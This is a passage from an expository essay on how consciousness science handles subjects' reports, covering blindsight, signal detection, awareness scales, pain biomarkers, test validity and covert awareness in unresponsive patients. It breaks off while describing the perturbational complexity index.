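The light is a convenient example, however, because both people can see it. If the subject had a headache instead, the experimenter could not observe it by turning his head. He might have had similar headaches, which Velmans considers enough to make an experience public in a weaker sense, but he would have to rely on her report to know that she had one now. The remaining problem about the observer is then mostly the familiar difficulty of learning about other people's experiences and explaining them in physical terms.

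### What a model has to assume

A model of mind and body might assume the existence of experience, a way of identifying it, or a theory of its nature. Schrödinger, Bitbol and Hanna give good reasons to accept only the first assumption. You can agree that you are consciously reading a sentence without having a view on whether reading it is a physical process.

Whether illusionists reject even this depends on what people mean by "consciousness". Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, argues that the existence of phenomenal consciousness can reasonably be doubted in some senses of the term but not in others. He considers the dispute fundamentally terminological because illusionists use a sense that permits doubt and their opponents use one that does not. Someone with a headache, for example, can hardly doubt that it feels some way, but may well doubt that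 the feeling has special non-physical properties. Frankish has welcomed Schwitzgebel's definition as a neutral account of what theories of consciousness should explain, although he denies that it captures the richer concept he rejects.

Researchers also need some way to pick out experience, as the problem of definition shows. They can do this with examples, without a theory, provided the examples have something important in common.

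To measure consciousness, researchers also have to assume that experience varies with something they can observe, and they may have to take a position on whether people have experiences they cannot report. That position is already a small part of a theory of consciousness, though much less than a solution to the mind-body problem. Explaining experience requires a theory of its nature, but researchers can treat the theory as a hypothesis and compare it with others. They need to assume part of it in advance only if they want to derive the physical basis of experience from experience itself, as supporters of integrated information theory do.

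Some of these assumptions are more secure than others. Almost everyone accepts that experience exists in some sense, and Schwitzgebel's examples are mostly uncontroversial. The assumption that reports vary with experience is harder to defend. Gamez points out that researchers can check whether a person's reports are consistent with one another, but says they have no ultimate way to establish that the reports correspond to the experience.

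## What are people's reports evidence of?

When someone in an experiment says she saw a faint light, the experimenter can take this as evidence that she had a certain experience, or only as evidence that she believes she had one. This choice affects what the experimenter can claim to have explained, though it seldom changes how anyone runs the experiment.

### The experience or the belief

Chalmers treats the experience that a report conveys as the datum. A chemist accepts a colleague's measurements unless she has a reason to doubt them, rather than merely noting that the colleague wrote down some numbers. Chalmers thinks researchers should treat reports of experience the same way. Nobody can directly test the assumption that reports reflect experience, but physicists cannot directly test their assumption that perception reflects an external world either.

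The comparison is imperfect, because a chemist can repeat a colleague's measurement but nobody can have another person's headache. Dennett (2003), in *Who's On First?*, defends a more cautious method called heterophenomenology, the phenomenology of someone else. The experimenter interprets what the subject says and lists her beliefs about her own experience without deciding whether any are true. Dennett admits that this can be a bit creepy. If you ran into his laboratory to warn him about a fire, he would write down that you believed the building was on fire and ask what that belief was like.

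He treats reports as evidence only of what people believe about their experiences, for two reasons. Any experiences you don't believe you have are as inaccessible to you as they are to the experimenter. And if you believe you have experiences that you don't have, the belief is what needs explaining.

Dennett thinks psychologists already work this way. In 1971, Shepard and Metzler published an experiment in which people looked at pairs of line drawings and judged whether both showed the same object from different angles. Most people said they rotated one of the drawings in their mind. Shepard and Metzler timed the answers instead of relying on these reports. People took longer when the angle was greater, as if they were turning an image at about 60 degrees per second. Other psychologists soon proposed different explanations of the timing.

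However, the psychologists doubted only whether people really solved the problem by rotating an image. They had no reason to doubt that it felt that way. Chalmers says most researchers accept a report about how things feel unless they have a specific reason not to. Velmans calls this policy critical phenomenology, and in *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology* he points out that Dennett collects reports of redness and itchiness but denies that such qualities really exist. Dennett challenged Chalmers and Velmans to describe an experiment that their approach allows and his forbids, and Chalmers concedes that there isn't one.

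Dennett and Chalmers disagree about what a science of consciousness has to explain. Dennett thinks it would be enough to explain why you believe your coffee tastes bitter and why you say so, while Chalmers thinks that would leave something out even if your reports were never wrong. Harnad makes the same objection in *Harnad on Dennett on Chalmers on Consciousness*. He lets Dennett include any data he likes, even the feelings themselves, but says this still wouldn't explain why a pinch hurts. Dennett's neutrality is a sensible way to start collecting data, but it does not show that explaining people's beliefs is enough.

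### How reports go wrong

People can misjudge an experience while they are having it. Most people think they see everything in front of them in roughly uniform detail. In a draft that Harnad quotes, Dennett says that even cognitive scientists can be startled by how badly they identify a playing card at the edge of their vision. They held a false belief, but it is not obvious whether they mistook a blurry experience for a sharp one or only overestimated what they could identify. Describing an experience is also difficult because it requires attention, which Chalmers notes may change the experience.

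People may also forget an experience before they can report it. Dennett discusses experiments in which people are shown a word for an instant, followed at once by a pattern that masks it, and then complete a word beginning with "fri". They tend to write "fright" if the hidden word was "scared" and "frigid" if it was "cold", although they sincerely say they saw no word. They may have processed the word unconsciously, or they may have experienced it and immediately forgotten it because of the mask, and they cannot tell which.

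Dennett thinks we might eventually be able to use a theory to determine whether people experienced what the mask hid and then forgot it. Suppose the mask hid a feature that, in every other situation, people could detect only when they were conscious of it. If the feature still influenced them, we would have a fairly good reason to say they had. They would learn this about themselves from the theory. The proposal is reasonable, but it weakens the first half of his dilemma, because scientists could then find evidence of experiences that people don't believe they had.

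People also differ in how much they need to notice before they say they noticed something. In *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025) describe an 1884 experiment in which the philosopher Charles Peirce and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow tested themselves. They felt a gentle pressure on a finger, then a slightly stronger or weaker one, and rated from 0 to 3 how clearly one seemed stronger. Even when they gave a rating of 0, they guessed correctly which was stronger well over half the time. In 1956 the psychologist Eriksen objected that such ratings might show only where people set their threshold for reporting something. Many psychologists then turned to tests of performance.

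### Saying "not seen" and guessing right

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can detect something from how willing they are to report it. In a hypothetical experiment, a faint light appears on half the trials. On each trial, the person's visual system produces a signal whose strength varies because of noise. The strength follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 without the light or 1 with it. The person says "seen" only if the signal exceeds their threshold.

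| Her threshold | "Seen" when there is a light | "Seen" when there is no light | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (relaxed) | 69% | 31% | 1 |
| 2.5 (cautious) | 7% | 0.6% | 1 |

Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the average for trials with a light and the average for trials without one. With the cautious threshold, she says yes on 7 percent of trials with a light, so the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the average for those trials. She says yes on 0.6 percent of trials without a light, so the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the average for those. The difference, 1, is her d′. The relaxed threshold gives the same d′, so her caution changes her answers but not how well she detects the light.

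Now suppose the light appears in one of two intervals and she has to say which. She can pick the interval with the stronger signal, so she doesn't need a threshold. The difference between the two signals has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of √2, so she is right 76 percent of the time. She is still right about 75 percent of the time on trials where both signals were below 2.5 and she would have said "not seen" to each.

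An experimenter might be right to conclude that she perceived the light unconsciously, but her answers can't establish this, because we haven't specified how strong a signal has to be before it comes with an experience. If experience starts at 2.5, she perceived many lights unconsciously, but she would give the same answers if it starts at 1 and she often had a dim experience that she didn't consider worth reporting.

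Some researchers therefore count people as unaware only if their forced guesses are no better than chance. This avoids relying on anyone's threshold, but Jimenez and colleagues point out that it equates being able to discriminate something with being aware of it. On that assumption, Peirce and Jastrow must have been aware of differences they could not feel.

### Blindsight

Blindsight is the best-known case of people denying that they see things they can discriminate. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* (2014) describes early experiments with a patient, DB, who tried to move his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed. His eye movements only weakly matched the light's position, but he was much more accurate when he pointed with a finger. Schwitzgebel says in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*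 that blindsight patients get up to 90 percent right on some tasks.

Blindsight patients may be like the cautious person in the example. According to *The nature of blindsight* (2022), some researchers think these patients have severely degraded conscious vision and are extremely reluctant to call it seeing. Some patients do better when asked to report being "aware" of a signal than when asked about "seeing" it. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, found the usual signs of blindsight in a patient known as GR, but a further experiment suggested that GR had degraded conscious vision. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested a woman who had lost her entire left primary visual cortex. Whether she seemed to have blindsight or degraded conscious vision depended on how they asked her to report her experience.

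Caution does not seem to explain every case. In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, Yoshida and Isa (2015) tested two monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side. The monkeys used eye movements to answer both a yes-or-no question and a forced choice about the same stimuli. They were significantly more sensitive on the forced choice, whereas the person in the example above has a sensitivity of 1 on both kinds of question, however cautious she is.

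A threshold that kept changing could produce this gap by making the yes-or-no answers less consistent. But the monkeys showed no such gap for faint stimuli on their healthy side, so the threshold would have to keep changing only on the damaged side. Something more than caution is probably involved, although low sensitivity on yes-or-no questions does not prove that there is no experience at all.

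The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau uses blindsight to argue that consciousness and the ability to discriminate are different things. He thinks researchers studying what consciousness does should compare conscious and unconscious cases in which people discriminate equally well. Schwitzgebel objects that height and bone length can also vary separately, since people are one or two centimetres taller in the morning, but that controlling for bone length would still be a mistake in a study of whether height helps basketball players. Similarly, if global workspace theory is correct, being able to discriminate something may be part of being conscious of it.

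### What does a clarity rating measure?

Researchers developed the Perceptual Awareness Scale to avoid forcing people to choose between "seen" and "not seen". They asked people to devise their own scale for rating how simple shapes looked to them, and almost everyone settled on four steps:

- No experience at all.
- A brief glimpse, meaning a vague sense of having seen something without any shape or colour.
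- An almost clear image.
- A clear image.

Someone with a dim experience can now say so. But researchers also use the scale to measure how conscious someone is of a shape, and Michel (2019), in *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, argues that nobody has shown it does that. He calls the problem of knowing whether a procedure measures what it is meant to measure the coordination problem. For example, you can use a column of mercury to measure temperature only if you know how the two are related, and you seem to need a way of measuring temperature to find that out.

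People using the scale rate how clear their experience is. Michel worries that clarity may be a property of what people are conscious of, rather than of their consciousness of it. Someone looking at a tree in thick fog might be fully conscious of a blurry tree. So a rating of "a brief glimpse" could mean that a person was only slightly conscious of a shape, or that she was fully conscious of a shape that her visual system had represented vaguely. People who give higher ratings also do better at discriminating shapes, but Michel thinks this doesn't help decide between the two interpretations, because a clearer representation would improve performance no matter how conscious of it they were.

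This affects the search for neural correlates. The leading candidates include two electrical responses to a picture. One peaks after about 200 milliseconds towards the back of the brain, and the other peaks after about 300 milliseconds at the front. Andersen and his colleagues could predict people's ratings from activity at the back in the earlier period, but not from activity at the front in the later one. They took this as evidence that the earlier response is the neural correlate of consciousness. Michel replies that the earlier response might accompany the process that makes the picture clear or unclear, and that the picture might become conscious only with the later one.

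Skóra, Del Pin and colleagues (2021), in *No validity without a theory*, answer that a scale can be valid or invalid only according to some theory. The designers of this scale assumed that people can be conscious of something to different degrees, which show up as clarity. On that theory, clarity is the right thing to measure. Michel must be relying on another theory, but he doesn't say which. His view resembles higher-order theories and global workspace theory, though Skóra and colleagues point out that researchers who favour those theories also use visibility ratings.

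They are right that Michel's objection is really to the theory behind the scale. But his objection requires only that clarity and consciousness could differ, and he does not deny that consciousness comes in degrees. If the scale is valid only assuming its designers' theory, researchers can't use it as neutral evidence for that theory, or for the earlier brain response over the later one. Skóra and colleagues recommend that anyone using the scale state their theoretical assumptions, which would make the results easier to interpret but would not show that the assumptions are true.

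### Can experience outrun access?

In 2012, Block bet that researchers would settle within ten years whether experience requires access. Phillips (2018), in *The Methodological Puzzle of Phenomenal Consciousness*, thinks we don't yet know how to settle it. He focuses on the claim that a state is conscious only if its content is available for report, reasoning and action without further processing.

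Researchers have to start from cases they can agree on, which creates a puzzle that Block himself has emphasised. They identify conscious states by what people can say about them or do with them, so every agreed case of experience is also a case of access, and the agreed cases without experience are also cases without access. It is hard to see how anyone could use these cases to identify experience without access, or access without experience.

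Block thinks memory experiments provide such cases. The psychologist George Sperling ran a version of the letter-array experiment described earlier in which, after the letters disappeared, he cued people to report one row. They could report most of whichever row he cued, so their brains must have briefly stored most of the letters. Block infers that people experienced them all. Phillips accepts that the brain stored the letters but says that people may have experienced only those that reached a more durable memory.

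Researchers in Amsterdam tried to strengthen Block's case. They showed people an array of rectangles for a quarter of a second, and a second later a cue marked the place where one had been. Another array then appeared, and people judged whether that rectangle had changed orientation. Their answers implied that they had stored about ten rectangles, compared with just under six when the cue came after the second array had appeared. People were about equally good at knowing when their answers were right with either cue timing, and the researchers concluded that they had been conscious of the extra rectangles. But people rated their confidence only about the cued rectangle. Phillips points out that the cue had already made that rectangle accessible, so the ratings are not evidence about the others.

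Phillips applies the same reasoning to evidence on the other side. Sergent and her colleagues drew people's attention to the place where a faint stimulus had been, up to 400 milliseconds after it disappeared. This made people less likely to say they had seen nothing, and the researchers concluded that the late cue had made the stimulus conscious. Phillips replies that people might have experienced the stimulus anyway, and that the cue might only have kept them from forgetting it.

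### Experiments without reports

In no-report experiments, researchers try to infer what subjects perceive without asking them to report it. Hesse and Tsao did this using monkeys' eye movements. Frässle and his colleagues studied binocular rivalry in people using pupil size and a reflex that makes the eyes follow a drifting pattern.

Researchers first have to match these signs to reports. They can infer from a wider pupil that someone sees the darker picture only after finding that people's pupils tend to be wider when they report seeing it. Hesse and Tsao checked participants' eye movements against their button presses for the same reason. Researchers then have to assume that the match still holds when nobody is reporting.

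When people watched without reporting, Frässle and his colleagues no longer found differences in activity at the front of the brain, only further back. Many researchers think access depends on the front of the brain, so this result might look like experience without access.

Phillips thinks the experiment cannot show this. The researchers wanted to know what makes the picture switch, so they compared rivalry with a replay in which the pictures actually changed, and subtracted the replay's brain activity. If seeing a picture always requires activity at the front of the brain, that activity would occur in both conditions and the subtraction would remove it. The same frontal activity might also be necessary for seeing either picture, in which case it would not change when the picture did. And people who are only watching could still say what they see if asked, so they still have access to it.

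The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposes, as a longer-term solution, treating consciousness as a real grouping in nature and seeing which of its possible signs cluster together. If they form two clusters, one might be experience and the other access. Phillips replies that those who think experience requires access already believe in a "preconscious" stage, where information is ready for broadcast but the brain has not yet broadcast it. They could therefore say that one cluster is this stage and the other is both experience and access.

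Phillips makes a good case that none of these experiments gives us much reason to choose between the two interpretations, without claiming that no experiment could. One interpretation can still be more plausible than the other when both fit the same results, and Block hopes that one will eventually explain a wide range of evidence better.

### When a patient says it hurts

Doctors often have to decide whether to believe a patient who says she is in pain. In *Why pain biomarkers cannot replace the patient experience*, Vollert, Pogatzki-Zahn and colleagues (2026) say that self-report will always be the gold standard for measuring pain. A biomarker is a measurable biological sign, such as a pattern of brain activity. Woo, who works on pain biomarkers, agrees in *Towards a holistic understanding of pain in the biomarker age* (2026) that they cannot replace patients' reports. In *Consciousness,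 AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, Love relies on both papers when he says that no biomarker can prove or disprove another person's pain.

Existing biomarkers are poor predictors of reported pain in any case. *Biological markers and psychosocial factors predict chronic pain conditions* (2025) reports how well models could distinguish people who said they were in pain from people who said they were not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, models based on brain, bone, blood or genetic data scored between 0.55 and 0.59 for chronic pain and between 0.52 and 0.54 for acute pain. Models based on psychological and social factors, such as mood, sleep and stress, scored over 0.70 for pain in each part of the body and 0.92 for pain all over the body. Woo adds that a brain-scan model can predict one patient's chronic pain but fail completely on another patient.

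Doctors could trust even a much better biomarker only if it agreed with what people say, because researchers need reports to find out who is in pain. This is a good reason to believe the patient when the two conflict, though perhaps not always. If a biomarker had matched thousands of honest reports and the only exception was a man with a large insurance claim, it would be reasonable to suspect him of lying, though the biomarker would not prove it.

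Woo wants biomarkers to add to patients' reports, particularly for people whom doctors tend to disbelieve. These patients would benefit if doctors counted a positive result as support for their reports and ignored a negative one. But if a positive result makes pain more likely, a negative result has to make it at least slightly less likely. With scores as low as 0.59, a negative result should hardly affect a doctor's belief, but one from a much more accurate biomarker would be harder to ignore.

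## How can a test of consciousness be checked?

Researchers have to check tests of consciousness, like pain biomarkers, against what people say, but some patients cannot say anything. A laboratory can try a new virus test on people known to have the virus and people known not to have it. Researchers cannot do the same with unresponsive patients, because nobody knows for certain which of them are conscious. Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* that doctors would not need the test if they already knew.

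Doctors usually judge whether a patient is conscious by behaviour, which *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* describes as the clinical gold standard. But some brain-damaged patients' behaviour leaves doctors unsure. They can try a new test on healthy adults, whose reports most people trust, but it may not work as well on a damaged brain.

### What an accurate test would do

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. The Florentine experimenters who melted paraffin had a reasonable test of temperature, but it lacked construct validity as a test of heat. A consciousness test might similarly measure only the ability to report.

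A test's sensitivity is the proportion of conscious beings who pass it, and its specificity is the proportion of unconscious beings who fail it. (This is not the sensitivity written d′.) Suppose that 20 out of 100 unresponsive patients are conscious, and that a test has a sensitivity of 40 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. Eight of the 20 conscious patients will pass, and so will four of the 80 unconscious ones. A pass therefore raises the probability that a patient is conscious from 20 percent to about 67 percent. A fail is much weaker evidence, lowering the probability only to about 14 percent, because 12 of the 88 patients who fail are conscious.

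Both figures can differ between groups. For instance, a test that uses spoken instructions will be less sensitive for patients with damaged hearing.

Bayne and colleagues also discuss criterion validity, which is how well a test predicts a relevant outcome, such as a patient's later recovery. Doctors can measure this without knowing who is conscious now. But it is only indirect evidence that the test detects consciousness, because a patient might have experiences for years and never recover, or be unconscious for a month and then wake up.

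A test has face validity if its results fit ordinary judgements about who is conscious, and content validity if it covers every aspect of what it tests for. A test with content validity would show whether a patient was in pain as well as whether she was conscious. Bayne and colleagues think researchers can do without content validity if they only want to detect consciousness.

### The first thermometers

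Scientists once had a similar difficulty with temperature, and the philosopher Hasok Chang has written a history of how they overcame it. Michel uses this history in *Calibration in Consciousness Science* to defend consciousness research. Although he doubted that clarity ratings measure consciousness, he thinks the general problem has a solution.

The makers of the first thermoscopes, simple instruments for comparing temperatures, had no established theory of heat. They checked the instruments against their own sensations of hot and cold. They knew these sensations were sometimes wrong, but had no reason to think they were usually wrong. When the readings matched what people felt in ordinary cases, the makers had a little more reason to trust the instruments.

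Thermoscope makers then needed a reason to trust their instruments more than their hands. If you hold one hand in warm water and the other in cold water, then put both in lukewarm water, it will feel cold to the first hand and hot to the second. The water cannot be both, so at least one hand must be wrong. Thermoscopes didn't give contradictory readings like these, so they did better than hands where hands seemed unreliable, and they did just as well where hands seemed reliable.

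Later scientists spent years comparing thermometers to find out whether mercury was better than alcohol or air, and whether the type of glass mattered. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Henri Victor Regnault looked for a type of thermometer whose readings stayed the same however he varied its construction. He could reject a type that failed this test without knowing what temperature is.

This history shows that people can use an unreliable guide to develop a better one before they have a theory of what they are measuring. But the comparison with consciousness is imperfect, because two people can put their hands in the same bucket but nobody else can feel your headache. If two people describe their headaches differently, both may be right. Consciousness also may not be a single quantity, as temperature turned out to be.

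### Comparing procedures with different weaknesses

The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argues that researchers cannot calibrate introspective reports in this way because they have nothing to compare the reports with. On her view, introspection is supposed to be the only method of investigating experience, so preferring any one way of reporting over another is arbitrary.

Michel answers that researchers have two kinds of evidence. The first is how well people perform on a task, as measured by d′. It relies on the principle that the better someone's perceptual system picks up usable information about a thing, the more likely she is to be conscious of it. The second is what people report, which relies on the principle that people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. Both principles have exceptions, but Michel thinks each has some initial plausibility.

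Suppose a large picture of a squirrel appears on a blank screen for three seconds at a time, and you press a button whenever you see it. Your performance is good evidence that you were conscious of the squirrel. In easy cases like this, researchers can check whether a way of collecting reports agrees with performance, and the method gains some credibility if it does. Patients with blindsight perform well but deny seeing anything. Since people can usually tell what they are conscious of, Michel thinks this denial is a reason to doubt that performance is good evidence of consciousness in this case. A reporting procedure that agrees with performance in easy cases and also fits what blindsight patients say is therefore probably more accurate than performance alone.

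Comparing procedures is most informative when they have different sources of error. Reluctance to say "seen" will distort a participant's reports but not her d′, so if the two still agree, the reluctance probably has little effect. But a participant who has stopped paying attention may do badly on both measures, and their agreement would not reveal her inattention.

Researchers can reduce random errors, such as a participant pressing the wrong button, by averaging over many trials. They can also average over many people, much as you could measure a table with a dozen slightly inaccurate rulers. But averaging doesn't remove errors that people share, just as it wouldn't help if all the rulers were too short. When a stimulus is faint, for example, people tend to become more cautious about saying they saw it.

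For errors of this kind, Michel recommends modelling the procedure. The neuroscientists Stephen Fleming and Ray Dolan modelled a method in which people bet on their own answers. They briefly showed people a string of letters, followed by a mask. Each person decided whether the letters formed a word, then bet either £5 or 50p on being right. The idea is that people who saw the letters clearly will bet more. But people may dislike losing money so much that they bet low even when fairly confident.

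Fleming and Dolan worked out how an ideal gambler would bet, and how the bets would change if the gambler gave more weight to losses than to gains. Their participants bet like the second gambler, and the researchers used the model to estimate how strongly the dislike of losses affected each person. Others then developed versions of the test in which people could not lose money.

Researchers found this error and corrected it without a theory of consciousness. But the correction applies only to the step from a person's confidence to her bet. Even a perfect model of gambling would not show whether someone who was confident she had read a word had also had a visual experience of it.

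### Can other evidence overrule a report?

Michel's conclusion seems right to Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, but Mckilliam thinks two worries remain.

The primacy worry is that every other measure depends on introspection for its authority. People believe that good performance goes with experience because they have noticed the connection in their own case. If so, it is hard to see how performance could show that introspection was wrong. The bucket of lukewarm water does not answer this worry, because the water feels warm to one hand and cool to the other, so the person's own experiences conflict before anyone looks at a thermometer. Blindsight patients' reports contain no such conflict, since they consistently deny seeing anything.

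According to the arbitrariness worry, other evidence could in principle overrule a report, but in the disputed cases researchers have no good reason to trust the other evidence over the report, or the reverse. If two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, and you have no other evidence, you should believe neither of them. Researchers who take sides over blindsight may just be choosing the side that suits their theory.

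Some conflicts between people's reports and other evidence are easy to resolve. In Anton syndrome, people with damage to the visual areas of the brain can see very little but insist that their sight is normal and invent details of their surroundings. Researchers agree that these people don't see what they describe. Blindsight is more difficult because researchers disagree about how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

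Mckilliam answers both worries with another example involving buckets. You put your hand in one bucket and it feels cold, then put it in another and it feels much warmer, but your thermometer gives the same reading for both. Your sensations don't contradict each other, since the buckets could differ in temperature. But thermometers and hands have agreed so often that they must be responding to the same thing, and you can find nothing wrong with this thermometer. The best explanation is therefore that your sensations are inaccurate, even though people first trusted thermometers because they agreed with hands.

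He applies the same reasoning to mental imagery. Most people say that picturing their house is a bit like seeing it faintly, but people with aphantasia say they have no such experience. Researchers have found several physical differences between the two groups:

- When most people imagine a red or a green pattern, they become more likely to see that pattern first in binocular rivalry. People with aphantasia show almost no such effect.
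- Frightening stories affect the skin's electrical conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, much less in people with aphantasia. The two groups react about equally to frightening pictures.
- Most people's pupils respond to the brightness of an imagined object roughly as they would to a real one. The pupils of people with aphantasia respond only to the real one.

However, in one study, people who scored low on a questionnaire about the vividness of their mental imagery still took longer to match shapes when the angle between them was greater, as Shepard and Metzler's participants did.

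Suppose a man says he has vivid imagery but shows none of the three effects. The experiments might have gone wrong, or the effects might have nothing to do with imagery. If researchers find no fault in the experiments, and the effects keep appearing in other people who report imagery, the best explanation may be that he is mistaken about his experience.

The reverse case is harder. A woman who says she has no imagery might show all three effects because she has experiences she fails to notice, or because her imagery is unconscious. Some evidence suggests that imagery can be unconscious, since people who try not to imagine a red apple also become more likely to see red first. Mckilliam argues that if some people have only unconscious imagery, they should form a third group with distinctive features that researchers can look for. If a thorough search finds no such group, the woman is probably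 mistaken.

This is a good answer to the primacy worry, but it only partly answers the arbitrariness worry. Suppose researchers find the third group, and its members' brains differ from everyone else's. The difference might prevent their imagery from becoming conscious, or it might prevent them from noticing and reporting conscious imagery. To choose between these, researchers would again have to decide whether to trust the reports. The method is also better at finding one person's mistake than a mistake everyone makes. If everyone misdescribed imagery in the same way, the reports would still correlate with pupil responses and skin conductance, and nobody would stand out.

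### The natural kind strategy

Mckilliam's reasoning is an example of what Bayne and Shea (2020), in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, call the natural kind strategy. They model it on the study of hepatitis. Doctors used to diagnose hepatitis from signs such as yellow skin and fever. They noticed that one form spread in outbreaks, while another had a longer incubation period and no obvious chain of transmission. Researchers eventually discovered that different viruses caused the two forms. Doctors still look for yellow skin, but a test for the virus can now correct a diagnosis based on it.

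Applied to consciousness, the strategy goes roughly like this:

1. Collect many plausible signs of consciousness, such as verbal report, deliberate action and memory for events, without treating any of them as certain.
2. Find out which signs come and go together as people wake, sleep, lose consciousness under anaesthesia or become conscious of different things.
3. If some of the signs cluster, look for a mechanism that explains why.
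4. Use the mechanism to revise the list. Some of the original signs may turn out to be unreliable, and new ones may suggest themselves.
5. Repeat the process with the revised list.

Simpler strategies have trouble with some of these steps. If researchers accept a new test only because it matches the ordinary signs of consciousness, they can never use it to correct those signs. If they accept it because it fits a theory, it is only as credible as the theory, and no theory is widely accepted. Relying on a theory also risks circularity, because researchers need consciousness tests to find out whether the theory is true.

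Bayne and colleagues add that researchers should begin with people who can report their experiences, then apply the tests that work to neighbouring groups, such as people who are asleep or have brain injuries. If four tests agree in healthy adults but one disagrees with the others in patients, researchers should trust that test less in patients, and perhaps slightly less in healthy adults too. They would wait until later to apply the surviving tests to beings much less like us.

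The strategy can be used before the mind-body problem is solved. Bayne and Shea point out that even a dualist can use it, provided that experience always accompanies a certain physical kind as a matter of natural law. The strategy does require such a kind to exist, and there might be none, or several, as there were with hepatitis.

Someone might accept all this and still doubt that the cluster has anything to do with experience. Like Levine, the philosopher Peter Carruthers contrasts experience with water, because when people talk about the feel of an experience, they mean the feel itself and not a hidden mechanism behind it. On this view, the mechanism behind reports, memory and deliberate action might turn out to be the mechanism of access, in which case researchers would have been studying access instead of experience without noticing.

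Bayne and Shea reply that people can refer to a natural kind without intending to, so the felt quality people have in mind may be one. Bayne and Shea also want the initial list of signs to include features of experience itself, such as its unity, as well as things that conscious people can do. Research groups that start with different signs might still converge on the same mechanism.

This reply shows only that the cluster could be experience. Finding a virus was enough to explain hepatitis, but because of the explanatory gap, a mechanism that explained every sign of consciousness might still seem to leave out what experience feels like. Researchers therefore have to assume that whatever makes people talk about their experiences is closely connected with those experiences. That assumption is reasonable for someone who can talk, but it helps much less in deciding whether people also have experiences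 they cannot report, because most of the signs on the list are signs of access.

### Imagined tennis

Patients in a vegetative state, now also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, are awake some of the time but show no behavioural sign of awareness. Patients in a minimally conscious state show slight and unreliable signs, such as following a moving object with their eyes. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues scanned the brain of a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state while asking her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking around her house.

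When she was asked to imagine tennis, activity increased in the supplementary motor area, which is active when people imagine coordinated movements. The instruction about the house produced activity in areas involved in navigation. Her results were statistically indistinguishable from those of 12 healthy volunteers.

Critics suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered the woman's brain activity automatically. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007) replied in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* that automatic responses to words usually last a few seconds and occur in areas that process language. The woman's activity occurred in other areas and continued for 30 seconds, until the researchers told her to rest. They also scanned a volunteer who heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" without being told to imagine anything, and found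 no sustained activity in the areas that had been active in the woman. This result supports their interpretation, but it comes from only one volunteer.

The neurologist Lionel Naccache raised a different doubt, according to *The Psychologist*. He asked why the woman never moved deliberately if she was conscious, since the parts of her brain that control movement seemed undamaged. A later study makes covert awareness in general more convincing. According to *Electrophysiological and Neuroimaging Studies*, five out of 54 patients could deliberately control their brain activity by using imagery, and one of them used it to answer simple questions correctly, which an automatic reaction to the word "tennis" would not explain.

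Bayne and colleagues call this way of defending a test "redeployment". Doctors already accept that a patient who squeezes a hand on request is conscious, so they have reason to accept that a patient who imagines something on request is conscious too. The new test's credibility depends on the old one's, and any mistakes in the old test carry over to the new one.

Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, examined 353 adults with brain injuries at six centres. The patients had to perform mental tasks, such as imagining tennis or opening and closing a hand, during a brain scan, an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp) or both. Of the 241 patients who showed no sign of following instructions at the bedside, 60 (25 percent) passed. The rate was 32 percent among those in a minimally conscious state and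 20 percent (28 of 140) among those in a coma or vegetative state, which is also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. *Can she hear me?* suggests that the figure may be up to one in four for patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, but in this study 25 percent was the rate for all 241 patients.

The researchers also tested 112 patients who could visibly follow instructions or speak intelligibly. Only 43 of them (38 percent) passed. The mental tasks are probably harder than squeezing a hand, since patients have to understand the instruction, remember it and keep going for several minutes. Even some healthy volunteers failed in earlier small trials, where between 70 and 100 percent passed. So a patient's failure is very weak evidence that she is unconscious.

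It is also hard to estimate how many unresponsive patients can really follow instructions. Suppose, for illustration, that the test detects 38 percent of those who can, as it did with the responsive patients. The true proportion then depends on how often patients who can't follow instructions pass by accident:

| Accidental passes among patients who can't follow instructions | Unresponsive patients who can really follow them |
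|---|---|
| 0% | 65% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 25% | Almost none |

Bodien and colleagues chose strict analyses to avoid accidental passes, so the top rows of the table are more plausible than the bottom ones. But nobody can measure accidental passes directly in unresponsive patients, and the share of patients who passed ranged from 2 to 45 percent across centres.

The scans and the EEGs also agreed very poorly. Their agreement was between 0.02 and 0.04 on the kappa statistic, where 0 means two tests agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 means they always agree. Two tests that each miss most conscious patients will often miss different ones, so low sensitivity could explain part of the disagreement. Patients' awareness may also have fluctuated between the tests. Still, if agreement between procedures is a reason to trust them, we should be somewhat cautious about both when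 they agree this little.

A convincing pass shows that a patient understood an instruction and followed it for some time. Strictly, this is evidence of access, but we infer experience from access whenever someone squeezes a hand on request, and it would be strange not to do so here. A pass reveals little about what the patient's life is like. She might be in pain, but she can't report it by imagining tennis unless someone asks.

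### A magnetic pulse and a compressed recording

Patients who cannot hear or understand instructions need a different kind of test. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A theoretically based index of consciousness independent of sensory processing and behavior*, proposed one that does not require them to do anything. It produces a number called the perturbational complexity index, in the following way:

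1. A coil held against the head sends a magnetic pulse into the cortex.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical response for about 300 milliseconds. The researchers in *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* used 62 channels.
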